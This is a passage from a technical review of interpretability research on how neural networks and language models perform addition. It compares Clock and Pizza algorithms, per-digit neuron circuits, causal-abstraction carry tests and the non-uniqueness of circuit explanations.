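Work on much smaller networks shows how two procedures can look alike, and which measurements tell them apart.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two nearly identical one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other's attention gave every position the same weight whatever the input. Both represented the numbers as points on circles and answered every problem correctly. The network with ordinary attention used the Clock algorithm, which adds angles by multiplying coordinates. The network with fixed attention used a different procedure, which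 Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza algorithm.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The point halfway between 12 and 4 lies in the same direction but nearer the centre, and the point halfway between 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add to 4 on the clock. A midpoint anywhere on the line through 2 and 8 therefore means the answer is 4, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to find which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. It can do this with absolute values, which are easier for its neurons to compute than products.

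The procedure has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. This weakness also appears in the scores that the two algorithms give to a possible answer c on one circle:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))  
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle of one step. For the correct answer, the Clock score is always 1, while the Pizza score shrinks as a and b move further apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues turned such differences into measurements:

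| Measurement | Ordinary network (Clock) | Fixed attention (Pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |

Gradient symmetry compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the first number's vector and in the second's. Averaging treats the two vectors alike, so the responses should match. Distance irrelevance compares how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs of numbers the same distance apart with how much it varies among all pairs. A low value means distance explains most of the variation. With only one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% of problems right, and none at certain distances. Several circles together can prevent these failures, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

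A good fit to one formula would not have been enough to identify the algorithm. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%, so someone who tried only the Clock formula might have accepted it.

Networks with partly fixed attention tended to learn the Pizza algorithm when attention was weak and the Clock algorithm when it was strong, and some may combine the two. Many networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers met a strict criterion for circles.

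McCracken and colleagues, who argue that such networks all use an approximate Chinese remainder theorem, later examined this Pizza network. Its neurons, much like those in a Clock network, respond to roughly evenly spaced numbers. In one group, a neuron that is strongly active at a number is also strongly active four places away in either direction. So the two networks narrow down the possible answers similarly but combine the operands differently, and this difference affects which pairs become difficult when circles are missing.

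The same ambiguity exists in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark found circles for the operands and the sum in GPT-J but could not isolate the step that combines them. A distance test might help. Both 40 + 44 and 17 + 67 equal 84, but on the circle of period 100, 40 and 44 are close together while 17 and 67 are opposite each other. If GPT-J averages points, this circle should support the answer to 17 + 67 less strongly than the answer to 40 + 44.

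### A circuit for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues tested whether separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits. They selected the MLP neurons whose activations best distinguish the calculations in one column, then copied those neurons' activations from one problem into another. In their example, they copied the activations of the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578. If these neurons control only the units digit, the model's answer should change from 578 to 573.

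The table shows how often the answer changed to exactly the intended mixture, in per cent of 200 pairs of problems:

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49 | 19.5 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |
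| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64 | 53 | 54.5 |

The model would almost never produce an intended answer such as 573 by chance, so even the lower rates show that the neurons affect particular digits. For addition in Llama 3 8B, copying the hundreds neurons raised the average probability of the intended answer from 0.23% to 45.79%, and no other mixture of the two results gained more than about 5 percentage points.

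The separation was less clean for the units. The intended answer gained 31 points, but the answer with both units and tens from the other problem also gained 11. The original answer lost 79 points, about 30 of which went to numbers that were not a mixture of the two results. The circuits are also large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in an average layer belonged to one of them. The table uses whichever selection threshold worked best for each circuit.

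None of these problems involved a carry, so each digit of the answer depended on only one column. Neurons that only output the finished digits would pass this test too, no matter how the model arrived at those digits.

Baeumel and colleagues therefore tried problems with carries in Llama 3 8B. They copied the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231. The answer should become 582 if these neurons also pass on a carry, and 572 if they don't. The probability of 572 rose far more than that of 582. Copying the tens neurons from 347 + 482 = 829 likewise favoured 528, the answer without a carry, over 628. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that a separate mechanism handles carries. But perhaps the model doesn't use a carry, and the tens neurons compute their digit in a way that already takes the units into account.

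Gemma-2-9B writes one digit at a time, so when it writes the hundreds digit, the tens digits matter only for the carry. At that step, Baeumel and colleagues found a large hundreds circuit, a tens circuit that shrank sharply after layer 31, and no units circuit. They suggest that the tens circuit may determine whether a carry affects the hundreds, which fits their lookahead account. Llama 3 must produce all three digits at once, so the two models may handle carries differently.

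### Rules, circles and digits in the same neurons

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristic neurons described by Nikankin and colleagues may be fragments of digit circuits. They looked at the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each digit in layers 15 to 24 of Llama 3 8B. One neuron in the units circuit responded to even results, and one in the hundreds circuit responded to results from 900 to 999. Both would count as heuristic neurons because they follow simple rules, but each rule concerns a single digit. Baeumel and colleagues call these results preliminary and did not count how many heuristic neurons fit the pattern.

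Some of the published rules do not fit the account in which each neuron belongs to a single digit's circuit. Whether a number is divisible by 8 depends on its last three digits, and whether a result falls between 150 and 180 depends on both its hundreds and tens digits. Neurons that follow these rules might still contribute to several digit circuits.

Some neurons also fit both the rule account and the circle account. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B include one that is active when the sum is odd and another that is active when both operands are even. They form the circle of period 2, but they could equally be described as following rules about odd and even numbers. The accounts differ because only the circle account requires the neurons for one period to work together to indicate the sum's position on the circle.

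A neuron's range rule can help check whether it belongs to a circle. If a neuron active between 150 and 180 belongs to a circle of period 100, it should also be active between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280. If it is active only between 150 and 180, it cannot belong to that circle. Circles are also unlikely to explain every rule, because divisibility by 8 doesn't match any of the periods that Feucht and colleagues found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100).

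The circle and digit accounts divide a number differently. Changing 578 to 548 changes only the tens digit, which leaves the number's positions on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 unchanged but shifts its positions on the larger circles. Changing 578 to 478 leaves its positions unchanged on all the circles up to period 100. The two accounts could describe the same mechanism if the tens neurons affected only positions on the larger circles, but they would be harder to reconcile if those neurons also affected positions on the small ones. Testing this requires examining both accounts in the same model on the same problems, which the existing studies did not do.

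### Does the procedure change with length?

The accounts could also all be right if a model adds differently depending on the numbers. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, looked for such changes in Gemma-2-2b. They sorted additions into 64 types, one for each combination of operand lengths from one to eight digits. For each type, they used activation patching to find the important attention heads, then compared the results across types.

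The maps fell into three main groups:

| Operands | Example | Where the important heads were |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 4 and 4 digits | Mostly layers 14 to 17, with some in layers 5 and 8 |
| One operand has a single digit | 8 and 1 digits | One cluster in early layers and another in later ones |
| Other lengths | 6 and 3 digits | Spread through the network |

Sums of two one-digit numbers had a distinct map, and the researchers suspect that the model recalls those answers. When the shorter number came first, more heads were important and the model was generally less accurate.

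Sun and colleagues conclude that Gemma-2-2b switches between algorithms, and give four-digit and eight-digit addition as their main example. But their groups depend mostly on whether the operands have the same length, so adding two four-digit numbers and adding two eight-digit numbers belong to the same group.

A model could also use different heads to carry out the same procedure. Gemma reads one digit per token, so the two units digits are five tokens apart in 4731 + 2658 but only two apart in 4731 + 8. It might need different heads to find the digits in each case, and then add them in the same way. Sun and colleagues didn't patch the MLP layers, because they assumed that these mainly recall facts, but in other models the MLP layers seem to do much of the calculation. The study is therefore good evidence that Gemma moves information differently for numbers of different lengths, but only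 weak evidence that it adds them differently. Sun and colleagues themselves describe the evidence as preliminary.

### Counting the explanations that fit

Even for a fixed set of problems, more than one explanation may pass every test. Méloux and colleagues counted the passing explanations for their tiny "exclusive or" network. An explanation has to specify which procedure the network follows and where in the network each step happens. For example, "exclusive or" can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which have different intermediate steps.

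They found 85 subnetworks that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect ways to match them to the network's activations. Many of these explanations disagree only about where a step happens, but both algorithms had perfect matches.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for candidate algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpreted subnetwork. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the counts, up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209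 valid subnetworks.

It is unclear how this carries over to addition in language models. "Exclusive or" has only four inputs, while two-digit addition has 10,000, so a wrong account of addition has many more chances to fail. But a language model also has far more places where a step might be found. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but argue that someone would have to show why.

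Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them down to one in the networks the paper studied. The paper suggests that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control the network. For other aims, it recommends stricter tests, including some that account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out.

### Cancelling a carry

Causal abstraction is one way to test whether a network uses a proposed procedure. Researchers match each intermediate value in the procedure to part of the network's activations. They then replace that part with the corresponding activations from another problem. The procedure passes if the network's answer matches the one the procedure predicts for the same swap. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts this with probing, which can find information that plays no part in the network's behaviour.

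The matching part can be a set of directions in the activations rather than a set of neurons. Distributed alignment search, the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), uses training to find directions that make the network behave as the procedure predicts when their values are replaced with those from another problem. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of problem pairs for which the network and the procedure give the same answer after the replacement.

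In column addition, 147 + 255 = 402 starts with 7 + 5 = 12, which gives a 2 and a carry of 1. If we change that carry to 0, the tens come to 4 + 5 = 9 with nothing to carry, and the hundreds come to 1 + 2 = 3, so the answer should be 392. An account based on rough size and last digit has no such carry to change.

Suppose the source is 613 + 125 = 738, which has no carry from the units. We copy the activations that we think hold the carry. Several answers are possible:

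| Answer | What the copied activations may contain |
|---|---|
| 392 | The carry from the units |
| 398 | The units total, 3 + 5 = 8, from which the model works out both the digit and the carry |
| 408 | The units digit only |
| 742 | The rough size of the result, which the model combines with the original last digit |
| 738 | The whole result |
| 402 | Nothing that affects the answer, or information that the model also has elsewhere |

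A single answer of 392 would not show that the activations hold a carry, because lowering a size estimate from about 400 to about 390 would also give 392. The test therefore needs sources of many sizes. If the activations hold a carry, every source without a units carry should give 392, and every source with one should leave 402 unchanged. If they hold a size estimate, the answer should vary with the size of the source. A carry should also work in other problems, so adding the carry to 143 + 252 should change the answer from 395 to 405.

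This pattern would strongly favour column addition. The account based on size and last digit would gain support if researchers could change the size by tens without affecting the last digit, and the last digit without affecting the size. Claude's answer to 36 + 59 changed from 95 to 98 when researchers reversed its features for the 6, but this doesn't distinguish the accounts, because column addition would also give 98 if the 6 had become a 9. If the answer stayed at 402 whatever the source, the question would remain open, because the researchers might have looked in the wrong place.

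### The carry test in language models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on two-digit sums in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In one example, the model is solving 17 + 25 = 42 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, so cancelling the carry should give 32. They searched for the carry in every layer, at the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt.

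With distributed alignment search, the models gave the predicted answer this often:

| Model | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 65% |

Half of the sources were random, and about half of those had the same carry as the original problem, so the answer should stay the same. The non-random half always required a change, so a replacement that did nothing would score about 25%. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma result as no better than chance and see only faint signs of a carry in Llama. The same method did much better on multiple-choice questions, where its best scores for finding the position of the right answer were 88% for Gemma and 84% for Llama.

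Even the faint signs of a carry in Llama may be misleading. Some source problems changed the carry but kept the operands' tens digits, such as 11 + 71 = 82 for the problem 17 + 75 = 92. Cancelling the carry in 17 + 75 should give 82, which is also the source's answer, so copying the tens digit of that answer would look like cancelling the carry. The carry seemed to appear in Llama's middle layers with these sources, but the researchers report a total failure with random ones.

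If a search limited to linear directions finds no carry in a model's activations, the model may not use a carry, or it may represent the carry in a form that the search cannot find. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes attempts with non-linear searches. A more flexible search could find a carry that a linear one missed, but it could also fit a procedure that the model doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports this problem in Llama 3.1 8B, where a search for the carry found features that work through spurious pathways. The model gets more than 99% of the sums right, yet linear searches cannot match its activations to a carry.

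Some transformers have a carry step that researchers can remove. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained two-layer networks on three-digit addition until they made no mistakes. Unlike language models, these networks produce all the digits of the answer at once. Kruthoff then set the output of the final MLP layer to zero. In sums without carries, each digit was still right at least 90% of the time. In sums like 147 + 255, where the units carry 1 into a tens column that adds up to 9, the tens digit lacked its carried 1 every time and the hundreds digit lacked it 88% of the time. Together, these two errors give 392 instead of 402.

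This shows that a transformer can learn to carry and what evidence of carrying looks like. Kruthoff found only suggestive signs of the same mechanism in three 7-billion-parameter language models. The transformers that learned to carry were trained only on addition, so they had no other use for their final layer.

Several procedures may also each partly fit the same network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested rival accounts of how GPT-2 small, after training on addition, adds three numbers. In layers 1 to 4, the activations fit an account in which the network still holds the three numbers separately. In layers 5 to 11, accounts in which it has already added two of the numbers fit with intermediate accuracy, regardless of which two. The network seems to move gradually from the separate numbers to their sum, so there may be no single layer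 where one account becomes right and the others wrong.
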